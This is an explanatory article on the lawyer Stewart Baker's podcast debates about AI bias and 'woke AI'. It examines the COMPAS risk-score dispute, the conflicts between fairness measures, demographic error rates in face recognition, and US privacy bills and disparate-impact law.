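# Stewart Baker and the Cyberlaw Podcast on AI Bias and "Woke AI"

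## Stewart Baker, his podcast and the terms of the dispute

Stewart Baker (1947–2026) was an American national security lawyer who spent part of his last years arguing about bias in artificial intelligence. Researchers, journalists and officials were warning that software which scores, sorts or recognises people often produces worse results for women and racial minorities. Baker distrusted the campaign that grew from those warnings. He argued that rules against "AI bias" would impose hidden racial and gender quotas, and that the companies behind the new chatbots were building left-wing values into them, creating what critics call "woke AI". He made the case in blog posts, debates and cartoons, and week after week on the Cyberlaw Podcast, which he hosted.

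Baker was general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, from 1992 to 1994. There he defended the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the police. He was the first head of policy at the Department of Homeland Security from 2005 to 2009. He spent most of the rest of his career at the Washington law firm Steptoe & Johnson, where he was a partner until 2024, according to Bracy's *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law, dies*. He died on 30 April 2026.

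### The podcast and its panel

Baker started the podcast in 2013. In a typical episode, a few guests each explained a story from the week's technology news and Baker argued with them. Many episodes also included an interview with an author or an official. The panel changed weekly, and a guest host occasionally filled in for Baker. Baker wanted the show to be argumentative. In the notes to one interview, Lawfare's *A McLaughlin Group for Cybersecurity*, he promised rapid-fire questions in the style of an old television shouting match and told listeners that the arguments were why they tuned in.

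The notes to each episode appeared on Lawfare, a site about national security law, and on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. The weekly news discussion ended with episode 500, dated 11 April 2024 in the podcast's episode list. Baker announced a hiatus "for some time and maybe forever", released one more interview eleven days later, and returned on 30 May 2025 with episode 502, *The Digital Fourth Amendment with Orin Kerr*. He described the return as brief.

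He also assembled a comic strip called Cybertoonz. *Cybertoonz 4*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2021 and subtitled "AI bias meets press bias", was made with free clip art and a comics program. Baker said it grew out of an endless project on AI bias and the biases of the people who kept writing about it.

Five of the many panelists are relevant here. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute and a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, opposed Baker on AI bias and formally debated him on it. Jane Bambauer, a law professor, was closer to Baker's side. Jim Dempsey was a policy adviser at a Stanford programme on technology and geopolitics. Mark MacCarthy, who wrote the book *Regulating Digital Industries*, argued with Baker about the purpose of AI regulation. Adam Hickey was a lawyer who had worked at the Justice Department.

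### What the show notes can prove

Most of what these people said to one another is recorded in writing only as a sentence or two by Baker. He wrote the show notes in the first person and gave his own view more space than the other side's, which got a clause. In the notes to episode 500 of *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, Baker spends most of a paragraph on his charge that a bipartisan privacy bill would bring in quotas. He then writes that "Adam Hickey and I debate the language of the bill", but includes nothing Hickey said. *Curing Bias or Causing It?* (Baker, 2022) represents Weaver a little better, with one sentence on his argument that AI passes on racism and sexism at second hand and will keep doing so until people force algorithms to explain their results. Weaver's position is recognisable, but the wording is Baker's and the reasons are missing.

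The wording also shifted between outlets. In June 2021 Baker and Bambauer discussed a report on AI bias from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. In *Are Stealth Quotas the Cure for AI Bias?* on Lawfare, Baker (2021) warned that many readers would see in the report an attempt to bring in "proportional representation quotas" by stealth. In the version on The Volokh Conspiracy, under the same title, that sentence has "racial and gender quotas". The phrases overlap but are not equivalent, so a critic who quotes only one may be answering a slightly different claim. The "I" in the podcast's notes also needs checking, because in episode 293 (The Cyberlaw Podcast, 2019) it refers to Maury Shenk, who was hosting in Baker's absence.

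Fuller records exist for some exchanges. Steptoe published transcripts of some episodes, including episode 252 of The Cyberlaw Podcast, and the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, published a transcript of the debate with Weaver alongside its *Artificial Intelligence and Bias*. One can say what a panelist argued if there is a transcript, a recording or an article by the panelist, but if there is only a note by Baker, one can say only that he and the panelist disagreed and roughly what about.

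### Impact, fairness and the two meanings of "bias"

In *Remembering Lawfare Contributing Editor Stewart Baker* (Antón, Chesney and colleagues, 2026), Herb Lin, a Stanford researcher who opposed Baker in most policy fights, recalled that Baker framed questions so that his own conclusion became almost inevitable. Lin said the only way to resist that conclusion was to reject the framing, and that he often noticed this too late. This section therefore uses a small hiring case to define the terms before turning to Baker's arguments.

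Suppose a warehouse has 90 interviews to offer for forklift driving jobs. A hundred men and a hundred women apply. A screening program passes everyone with a forklift licence, which is 60 men and 30 women.

The program has a **disparate impact** on women, which means that a neutral rule has a markedly worse effect on a protected group (people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law restricts discrimination). US law can treat such a rule as unlawful even when nobody meant any harm, unless the employer can justify it. Here the employer would presumably argue that forklift drivers need licences.

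**Individual fairness** means that the employer judges each person on relevant traits, regardless of group. The licence rule meets this standard because a man and a woman with the same licence get the same answer.

**Group fairness** instead requires some statistic to be similar across groups, and the outcome depends on which statistic is chosen. Under **demographic parity**, the definition that the word "quota" fits best, the statistic is the selection rate, so the warehouse must interview 45 men and 45 women. Fifteen men with licences lose their interviews to fifteen women without them.

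Group fairness can also mean that both groups have the same rate of false rejections, which is the share of people able to do the job whom the program turns away. If only licence holders can drive a forklift, the original rule meets this standard because it makes no false rejections in either group, even though it passes twice as many men as women. The 45–45 split does not meet it, because it turns away 15 of the 60 capable men, or 25%, and none of the capable women.

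Suppose instead that anybody with warehouse experience can learn to drive a forklift in a day, and that 60 of the men and 60 of the women have that experience. Every licence holder is among them, but more men hold the licence only because more of them had employers who paid for it. The rule still passes 60 men and 30 women, but now it rejects half of the capable women and none of the capable men. The licence has become a bad proxy for ability. A proxy is a variable that stands in for something the program does not measure. A better test would treat women more fairly and also find better drivers.

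Both versions of the story have the same gap in interviews but different base rates, meaning the share of each group that can do the job. A disparity in outcomes therefore doesn't prove that a tool is biased, which is a point in Baker's favour, but it doesn't rule out bias either. Baker tended to use "quota" for any pressure on an algorithm towards proportional results. That includes the 45–45 split, but it can also include replacing a bad proxy, which reserves no places for anyone.

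All of this concerns bias as unequal treatment of groups, but in this dispute the word also means political slant. Researchers show unequal treatment by counting decisions or errors by race or sex, and political slant by comparing a system's answers on contested political questions. A hiring program can reject capable women without producing a word about politics, and a chatbot can lean left while serving every user equally well. The two senses become entangled when a company corrects for unequal treatment and its critics see political slant, as happened with the image generator in Google's Gemini. Baker had deliberately been treating the two senses as one for years before that.

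### The interview with Kearns and Roth

He did so in the notes to bonus episode 291, an early written statement of his suspicion. The guests were Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, who discussed their book *The Ethical Algorithm*. The notes appeared on the Volokh Conspiracy on 5 December 2019 and on Lawfare on 6 December, the date also listed in the podcast's archive.

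In *Ethical Algorithms* (2019), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker said he had long suspected that the outcry over biased algorithms was largely a means of "smuggling racial and gender quotas and other academic social values" into their results. He conceded that his guests "may not agree with that formulation", but said the conversation had left him more sceptical that AI bias was the problem people made it out to be. The Lawfare version, *Ethical Algorithms with Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth* (Baker, 2019), lacks the sentence about smuggling but still says the guests may disagree with "my formulation". No formulation comes before that phrase, so the Lawfare text looks like a trimmed copy of the Volokh Conspiracy one, though it is unclear who trimmed it.

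Neither version gives the guests' answer. The closest substitute is the transcript of Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), an event less than six weeks later, on 14 January 2020, where Kearns and Roth presented the same book. They were not replying to Baker, but much of what they said bears on his charge.

Roth said that unfairness is typically a side effect of how models are built, not the work of a malicious engineer who wrote racism into the code. A company picks a reasonable-sounding target, such as accuracy or profit, and a machine learning program searches a vast space of possible models for the one that scores best on it. Kearns added two ways that unfairness gets in. If police stop and frisk one minority more often, they will find more contraband on its members, and a model trained on those records will rate the group as riskier. Even with clean data, a program designed only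 to minimise error will produce a model with a huge racial disparity if that model is even minutely more accurate.

Their remedy is to ask. Kearns's example was lending. First choose the group to protect, then the harm to protect it from, here the refusal of a loan to somebody who would have repaid it. Then, in place of the model with the lowest error, look for the model that solves

minimise error(h), subject to |FR₁(h) − FR₂(h)| ≤ ε,

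where h is a candidate model, FR₁ and FR₂ are its false rejection rates in the two groups, and ε is the largest gap the lender will tolerate. Set ε to zero and the rates must match exactly. Set it to 1, 5 or 25 percentage points and the demand loosens. Kearns called this a knob. Turning it towards equality generally costs accuracy, and accuracy is often money: if Google removed racial bias from the audience for its advertisements for science and engineering jobs, he said, it would predict clicks less well and lose revenue.

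Baker was right that the values enter the output on purpose, but Kearns and Roth wanted the choice made openly rather than smuggled in. Kearns placed the definition of fairness "firmly in the human domain", and Roth said the most a scientist could do was make the trade-offs visible to the people who had to decide. Their example also isn't a quota in the ordinary sense. The constraint applies to mistakes about creditworthy applicants and doesn't fix any group's share of the loans, just as the licence rule could pass twice as many men as women and still treat capable applicants of both sexes alike.

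Roth also thought that people in his field talked too much about trade-offs. He cited a health care product meant to direct extra care to the patients who needed it. Its makers had no data on health outcomes, so the model predicted future medical costs instead. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the model was biased against them. Better data would have made it both fairer and more accurate. Kearns added that better data would cost money, which was why the makers had used the proxy. The case still counts against Baker's suspicion, because the correction serves the product's own purpose and doesn't depend on academics' social values.

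US lending law forbids race as an input to a model, but Kearns strongly rejected the idea that this guarantees equality. A postcode predicts race fairly well, and his book with Roth gives an example in which hiding race from the model is certain to harm the group the ban was meant to protect. He advised regulators to specify the behaviour they wanted in the model's output. Anyone who believes, on grounds of individual fairness, that race should play no part in a decision would have to make a real concession to accept this, and better mathematics will not remove the need for it. Kearns also granted that some questions "bleed into affirmative action". A poor neighbourhood may be a worse credit risk today because banks refused it loans in the past, and lending there at a loss for a while might in time make it a good one. He said researchers had done very little work on such feedback loops.

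Kearns was less enthusiastic about explainability (the ability to say which factors led a model to a given output), which Weaver would later urge on Baker as a remedy. Kearns thought that fairness had several competing definitions, but that nobody had yet produced even one good technical definition of an interpretable model, partly because the definition depends on who has to interpret the model.

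The two men wanted government to set numerical standards. Roth had talked to New York regulators who were looking into complaints that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits. They told him that many lenders had the data to check for such gaps but preferred not to, because a plaintiff could demand the findings in a lawsuit and nobody knew what the rules required. Precise rules and compulsory audits would remove that excuse. They would also force a regulator to specify which rate the standard covers, and whether Baker's fear of quotas is justified depends on that choice. A tight enough limit on the gap in selection rates would almost determine how many women the warehouse interviews, while a limit on the gap in false rejections would leave that number open.

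## Risk scores and face recognition: the 2021 debate with Nicholas Weaver

On 4 May 2021 Baker and Weaver debated AI bias at an online Federalist Society event moderated by Curt Levey, a lawyer who had once worked at an AI start-up. The society's published transcript is the fullest record of Baker facing an opponent on the subject.

Weaver opened with the example of a machine learning program that learns to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves. It does well on pictures it has never seen, but only because it relies on the trees and snow behind the wolves, so it has trouble with sled dogs. Weaver worried that nobody may know what biases such a program's training data contains or which pattern the program found.

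Baker replied that people fill the second gap with the worst explanation available. When an algorithm cannot produce an explanation for its results, he said, they treat it as a person and assume that person is a bigot. He called this "misanthropomorphizing". The noun also appears in the description of the Federalist Society's *Is Artificial Intelligence Biased?*, another podcast with the same three speakers. Baker used it in print in October 2022, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas*. His main example in the debate was COMPAS.

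### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial score, from 1 to 10, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, its maker, Northpointe, derived the score from 137 questions, answered by defendants or from their criminal records, and kept the calculation secret. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

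ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who reoffended within two years. Its 2016 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and any new arrest, except for minor matters, as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants. The opposite error favoured white defendants, as 48% of white reoffenders had a low score, against 28% of Black reoffenders.

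Northpointe defended the score by citing how often its higher-risk predictions were correct. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could interpret a score in much the same way for both groups. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to a defendant it wrongly classifies as a future criminal.

Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica had counted only the high scores in a separate test and found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get one wrongly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a more serious flaw, a mistake in building the dataset that had inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding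 still held.

### Why the measures conflict

Baker responded to ProPublica by arguing that no tool could have passed both tests. If reoffending rates differ between two groups, he said, it is mathematically impossible for a tool to have both equal predictive value and equal error rates, so a critic can always find bias by picking the measure the tool fails.

He was right, as a small example shows. A tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people and works equally well for both in two respects: it catches 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

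| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 250 |
| Others it wrongly flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13.3%) |

An innocent member of group A is three times as likely to get a false flag, although the tool has no information about group at all. Nothing here depends on the numbers chosen. Let p be the base rate, c the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Out of N people the tool correctly flags cpN, so it must wrongly flag cpN(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

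false positive rate = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If c and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using COMPAS as the example. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, contains a related theorem for scores that run along a scale.

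If the county required a 40% false positive rate for both groups, the tool would have to wrongly flag 300 people in group B. If it still caught 150 reoffenders there, only a third of the people it flagged in group B would reoffend, against 60% in group A. This would remove ProPublica's complaint but also Northpointe's defence, and a sensible judge would start to discount group B's flags.

ProPublica had tried to avoid the problem by using the likelihood ratio, which it described as independent of the base rate. This is the share of reoffenders flagged divided by the share of others flagged, and it came to 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own figures, 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black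 ones, show the reverse. The ratio measures how far a flag shifts the odds from where they started, so if two groups start from different odds and end at the same ones, their ratios have to differ, as they do in the example above, where they are 1.5 and 4.5.

The theorem leaves open which measure to equalise, which is a choice about who should bear the mistakes. It also explains only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With the Black base rate and all other values kept at the white level, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 38%, but COMPAS's actual rate for Black defendants was 45%. COMPAS also caught 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, so it was flagging Black defendants more freely. The county could have narrowed that part of the gap by using a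 different cut-off for each race, but Baker would surely have objected on grounds of individual fairness.

### Policing data, proxies and a simpler model

Weaver also questioned the base rates used in the formula. Like Kearns, he warned that policing data reflects the biases of policing. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, the Black base rate is too high, and some of the score's "correct" predictions reflect police behavior rather than crime. Baker's arithmetic would still hold, but it would be a weaker defense of the score. Neither man estimated the size of the distortion.

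Weaver also shared Kearns's view that hiding race from a program does not make it fair, and added that a name and a postcode together are an even stronger proxy for race than a postcode alone. Levey objected that a program uses such proxies only to reduce error, without malice. Baker replied that US law forbids decisions based on a short list of traits with a history of abuse, such as race and sex, but has been slow to forbid everything that correlates with them. The law usually requires some sign that a proxy was used deliberately, as when lenders avoided Black neighbourhoods. He said that banning every correlate would impose quotas on every decision involving AI.

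Levey then asked whether a bail program should be allowed to count being male as a risk. Weaver called it "the $64,000 question". Baker guessed that COMPAS had predicted less reoffending by women and that ProPublica had made little of it, since nobody calls a tool sexist for favouring women. ProPublica had reported nearly the opposite. Women were 19% more likely than men with similar records to get a higher score, and women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended less often than men with the same rating (47.5% against 61.2%). Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. So COMPAS was biased against women here, and the obvious remedy was to let it take sex into account, which does not fit well with either man's position.

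They did agree that COMPAS was hardly worth using. Weaver said that a much simpler model based on prior criminal history got better results. Baker added that if you included age, "you don't need the AI at all". Neither named a study, but COMPAS's accuracy was low in ProPublica's test. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Northpointe's own rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy was 70%.

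Weaver went further and said the simple model removes every bias except the one that comes from policing. That can't be right if bias includes unequal error rates, because the same formula applies to a rule with two inputs as to a rule with 137. The simple model's real advantage is that a defendant can read and dispute it.

### The demand for explanations

Weaver mainly argued that whenever a machine makes a decision about a person, its operator should at least have to try to explain it. He doubted that the law needed to require much more. His model was consumer credit, where an applicant who is refused can get the underlying data and look for errors. He also wanted training data to be open to inspection, because companies treated both the data and the deniability of a black box as competitive advantages.

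But Weaver also thought the duty was impossible to meet. He said that getting AI to show its work was an open research problem, and that a system able to do so would not need to be AI. Applied strictly, his rule would have pushed machine learning out of many decisions about people. He might have accepted that, since he disliked the trend towards automating such decisions and, judging by COMPAS, the loss could be small.

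Baker was more hopeful about the technology. He suggested that one could vary the inputs, see how the outputs changed, and learn roughly which factors mattered. He thought human explanations were a poor standard, since people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards, and he suggested that a program built to explain its decisions might be as afraid of admitting to racism as the average American. By October 2022 he was less optimistic, writing in *Stealth Quotas* that most experts he had consulted thought the reasons for an algorithm's success could not really be explained.

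### Face recognition

Weaver and Baker were closer on face recognition. Weaver said that American systems kept doing much worse on African American faces and that their makers could not say why. He said the systems might have too little training data, or the task might be harder because freckles and moles show less contrast on dark skin. He thought the data was the more likely cause, because Chinese systems did better than American systems on Asian faces. Baker accepted both explanations and added one based on anatomy. If the software looks for bone structure, he said, it will struggle with dark faces, where shadows are faint, and with young and female faces, where fat hides the bone. Old, pale men like himself would be the easiest to recognize.

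Baker (2022) expanded on this in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, arguing that the problem was technical and mostly solved. In a 2012 study, he wrote, the best commercial systems found the right match for about 94.5% of men, white people and middle-aged people, but only 88.7% of Black people and 89.5% of women. By 2018, the best algorithms failed less than 0.2% of the time with good photographs. At the US border, the error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019, and a traveller's country of citizenship, a stand-in for race, made a negligible difference. In October 2022, he called claims of algorithmic bias "largely outdated, false, or incomplete".

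His figures are for missed matches, or false negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. Baker argued that a face that is hard to recognise is unlikely to lead to a false arrest, which is true of missed matches. The danger to an innocent person comes from false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, had already measured how error rates differ between groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on 18 million official photographs. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa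 and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In one-to-one comparisons, they were two to five times higher for women than for men. Baker's article cites other NIST tests but does not discuss these results.

Parts of the same report support him. Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which fits his point about training data. A few developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. Grother and colleagues also complained that people kept citing two studies as proof of bias in face recognition when those studies had tested software that guesses a person's sex. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, had already concluded, as Baker later did, that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small" differences of either kind.

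Later measurements make that hard to maintain as a general claim. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says that their error rates still differ between demographic groups, with some exceptions. For one algorithm, the chance of falsely matching two people of the same group was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* averaged NIST's figures for the ten best performers and found false positives about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. Ratios for narrow groups are noisy, and the chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation's researchers that the racial gap in practice was closer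 to a factor of 1.5.

A large ratio between two tiny false match rates can matter in a search, because the search compares one face with every face in a database. In NIST's worked example, the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. A search for a woman who is not in the database returns a wrong name about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man.

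Baker's point about light and contrast holds for missed matches, which NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes partly to under-exposure of dark skin. Under-exposure does not explain the false positives, whose rates vary between groups even in excellent photographs. NIST attributes those differences to training sets that lack diversity and to developers who did not train for equal rates. More data may therefore help, as both debaters expected, though the Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which balanced training data did not produce equal performance.

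### Checking the match, and disclosing the adjustment

Baker's fallback argument was that people can catch the machine's mistakes. In the debate he said that police should use face recognition to narrow a list of suspects and should never arrest someone just because the software found a match. Weaver agreed and proposed a rule that an officer must confirm any match before an arrest. He pointed out that a 1% error rate is tolerable when comparing two photographs but unworkable when searching a database of 10 million. (He said such a search would produce 10,000 false matches, but the correct figure is 100,000.) In his article, Baker called such safeguards "stunningly easy" to build.

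The Federation of American Scientists quoted that passage, attributed it to "one commentator", and disagreed. The software tends to fail on hard cases, where people fail too, and people are worse at recognising faces of other races. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people. Several had included some human confirmation. In Detroit, police put Robert Williams's picture in a photo array, and an employee of the store's insurance company, working from a poor video, picked him out. In New York, where the police have a detailed protocol, a victim identified Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller than the man she had described. A second look at a similar face adds little to the match, unlike independent evidence such as an alibi, a height or a phone record. Detroit now requires corroborating evidence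 before police put a suspect found by face recognition in a line-up.

Nine known cases are few compared with the thousands of arrests that began with a match, and Baker could fairly have said so. But in many police searches, the human check is the only safeguard. The systems used in these searches have traditionally returned a fixed number of lookalikes, however weak the resemblance, so the high-probability threshold that Baker's article relied on does not apply.

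Baker also proposed that legislators stop talking about fairness and instead require people to disclose every time they tweak results or use synthetic data to make an algorithm fair, and to state "exactly what your definition of fairness is". The COMPAS dispute is a good argument for requiring the definition, because a vendor who calls a risk score fair tells the buyer almost nothing without saying which rate is equal across groups.

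Weaver wanted more disclosure than Baker did. When Baker said that the first response to a disparity should be to look for more data, Weaver answered that outsiders would need to see the training data, and that only regulation would give them access. "That may well be", Baker said. Baker's own proposal covered only corrections to a model, so a company that left its first model alone would have nothing to report, even if that model had learned from arrests because nobody had a record of the crimes.

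## Privacy bills and the White House blueprint: do bias rules lead to quotas?

Baker's call for companies to disclose their fairness adjustments came from a larger argument he made in October 2022 in *Stealth Quotas*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. He wrote that Americans had largely rejected quotas, and that even voters in California and Washington state had recently kept bans on race and gender preferences. He thought rules against AI bias would bring quotas back without a debate. He had in mind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House had released the week before, and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). A House committee had approved that bill 53 to 2 in July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

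### From disparity to quota

According to Baker, both documents treat the disparity itself as the harm, whether it comes from recent discrimination or from history and individual choices. He says nobody can separate the legitimate reasons for a disparity from the illegitimate ones inside a trained model, so a developer cannot remove only the unfair part. In his view, the developer can only train the model on invented data about a fairer world or penalise it whenever its results have the wrong demographics. Either way, the model learns to produce proportional results, which Baker calls a quota.

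Baker used the word "stealth" because the vendor does this training before it sells the tool, so the buyer sees only a product labelled free of bias, and the people turned down learn only that the computer rejected them. Even if one of them found out, Baker argued, the ADPPA would block a lawsuit, because its ban on discrimination exempted efforts to prevent discrimination or increase diversity.

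His example was an Ivy League college that trains a model on ten years of applications and the grades those applicants later earned. The model would be very good at picking future high achievers, and Baker expected it to pick disproportionately many Asian students and few from other minorities. The White House and the bill's drafters would then want the designer to retrain it until it recommended fewer Asian students. The retrained model would still find the best students within each group, but some Asian applicants would lose their places because of their race.

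Developers can do this by turning Kearns's knob all the way towards equal selection rates, but the claim that they can do nothing else is weak. The makers of the health care product that Roth described could have reduced its bias by predicting illness instead of cost, without opening up the model or fixing any group's share. A college also has choices before it trains a model, since grades are only one measure of a good student. Even face recognition, Baker's favourite case, counts against him, because by his own account better technology had shrunk the disparities.

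### What the two documents required

The White House Blueprint's chapter *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex or another protected trait. Baker quoted the word "unjustified" but wrongly claimed that the framework did not allow any justification. The chapter calls for organisations to document each disparity together with "a justification for any continued use of the system". Baker also wrote that the Blueprint "would force" the elimination of disparities, but it had no power to do so. JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI* describes it as nonbinding and not US government policy.

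Other passages give him more support. The chapter says that disparities that could cause meaningful harm or violate equity goals "should be mitigated", with no exception for justified ones. It also says that developers should compare several models and select the one with the least adverse impact, without requiring that model to be as accurate as the others. Taken literally, this would favour choosing people by lottery, since accuracy would not count. The chapter advises against using demographic data in design but makes an exception for countering discrimination, the use that worried Baker.

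Many of the chapter's examples have little to do with quotas, though. One hiring tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". More than 500 universities used a model to predict which students would drop out. It took race as an input and was up to four times as likely to label Black students high risk as it was similar white students. Removing race from that model would satisfy Baker's own standard of individual fairness.

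The ADPPA was closer to his description. The text before the U.S. Congress required large data companies to describe how they mitigated potential harms from their algorithms, including "disparate impact" by race or sex, and required developers to evaluate many algorithms in advance to reduce the risk of such harms. The bill had no exception for justified disparities, although large companies also had to assess whether an algorithm was necessary and proportionate for its purpose. Access Now, a digital rights group that welcomed an early draft, also thought the draft would "prohibit disparate impact in AI algorithms".

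But Baker overstated the bill's text when he wrote that it expressly mandated eliminating disparate impacts in housing, education, employment and other fields. He had joined two separate items from a list, and a company can mitigate a disparity without eliminating it. He also defined disparate impact as any outcome out of proportion to a group's numbers in society, a definition that does not appear in the bill.

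His claim about lawsuits was the weakest. The bill banned discriminatory uses of personal data, then exempted "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination" and "diversifying an applicant, participant, or customer pool". Baker left out "self-testing" when he quoted the bill, which made the first exemption look much wider. Both exemptions applied only to the new ban ("this subsection"), and another section preserved other federal law unless the bill provided otherwise. A rejected Asian applicant could therefore still have sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Supreme Court applied in 2023 when it ruled against Harvard's race-conscious admissions. Private parties could not have sued a company for failing to reduce a disparate impact, because only the Federal Trade Commission and state officials could enforce that part of the bill.

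### The panelists' reactions

Baker's panelists were divided. Baker wrote that he and Bambauer largely agreed about the Business Software Alliance's report when they discussed it in June 2021. They found it careful and well written but "a policy catastrophe in the making", mainly because it treated one of the most divisive issues in American life as a problem for technology to solve. Baker introduced the warning about quotas with "I argue", so it is unclear from the notes whether Bambauer shared it.

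Weaver rejected the quota argument when the Blueprint came up in October 2022, though Baker wrote that they both saw the lack of explainability as a big problem. In May 2023 the argument provoked "lively pushback" from Dempsey and MacCarthy, but Baker did not give their reasons. A more developed reply comes from US employment law, where courts have dealt with disparate impact for half a century.

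### How employment law treats a disparity

Showing a disparity is only the first step in challenging a hiring practice. The challenger must show that the practice screens out one group at a markedly higher rate. The employer can then defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity, as the law professor Pauline Kim explains in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). If that defence succeeds, the challenger can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

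Suppose that 200 white and 200 Black candidates apply to a call centre, which uses a scoring program to choose 120 of them. It could use any of three programs:

| | White candidates chosen | Black candidates chosen | Chosen candidates who do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) | 90 of 120 |
| Program B | 66 (33%) | 54 (27%) | 90 of 120 |
| Program C | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 84 of 120 |

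The call centre uses program A, which chooses Black candidates at half the rate of white ones. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, so the challenger gets past the first stage. The call centre then shows that 75% of the people A chooses do the job well, compared with 50% of all applicants. If a court accepts this as business necessity and nobody can suggest a better program, the call centre wins and may keep its two-to-one disparity.

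Suppose the challenger notices that A weighs how far candidates live from the office, which has little to do with how well they work. Program B replaces distance with a short typing test, finds just as many good workers and has a ratio of 0.82. If the call centre refuses to switch to B, it can lose the case. But B scores everybody by the same rule, reserves no jobs and still chooses 12 more white candidates than Black ones.

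Program C is program A with a lower pass mark for Black candidates. This one is a quota, and the law does not require it. Since 1991 the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from using different cut-offs by race on employment tests.

In *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, May 2024), Baker wrote that the business necessity defence clearly protects few if any job qualifications that have a disparate impact. He quoted the law professor Gail Heriot, who argued that everything has a disparate impact on some group and had offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find a real job qualification without one. He also cited a Supreme Court warning that the threat of liability can leave employers little choice but to use numerical targets in hiring.

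That incentive is real, since adopting C may be cheaper than searching for B. But employers also have reason to fear lawsuits from candidates whom C disadvantages. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion test because no Black candidate would have been promoted. Baker gave no figures on which fear usually has more influence on employers. His point about secrecy matters here, because New Haven's firefighters knew what the city had done, while a white candidate rejected by program C might never find out why.

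### Choosing between equally accurate models

If the call centre prefers Program B because it chooses more Black candidates, a white candidate whom Program A would have chosen might say that he lost the job because of his race. Kim answers that the candidate was never entitled to A's result, because there is no single correct model. Designers must choose what to predict, which data to use and what type of model to build. Even drawing a different random sample of training data, or adding one person to it, can change the outcome for some individuals. Models that perform equally well overall can produce different results for a substantial number of people.

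Kim compares this with *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool. The court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people is not a legal injury to white men. But Kim thinks that some adjustments are probably illegal, and that the law is uncertain when a model uses race itself to make predictions about individuals.

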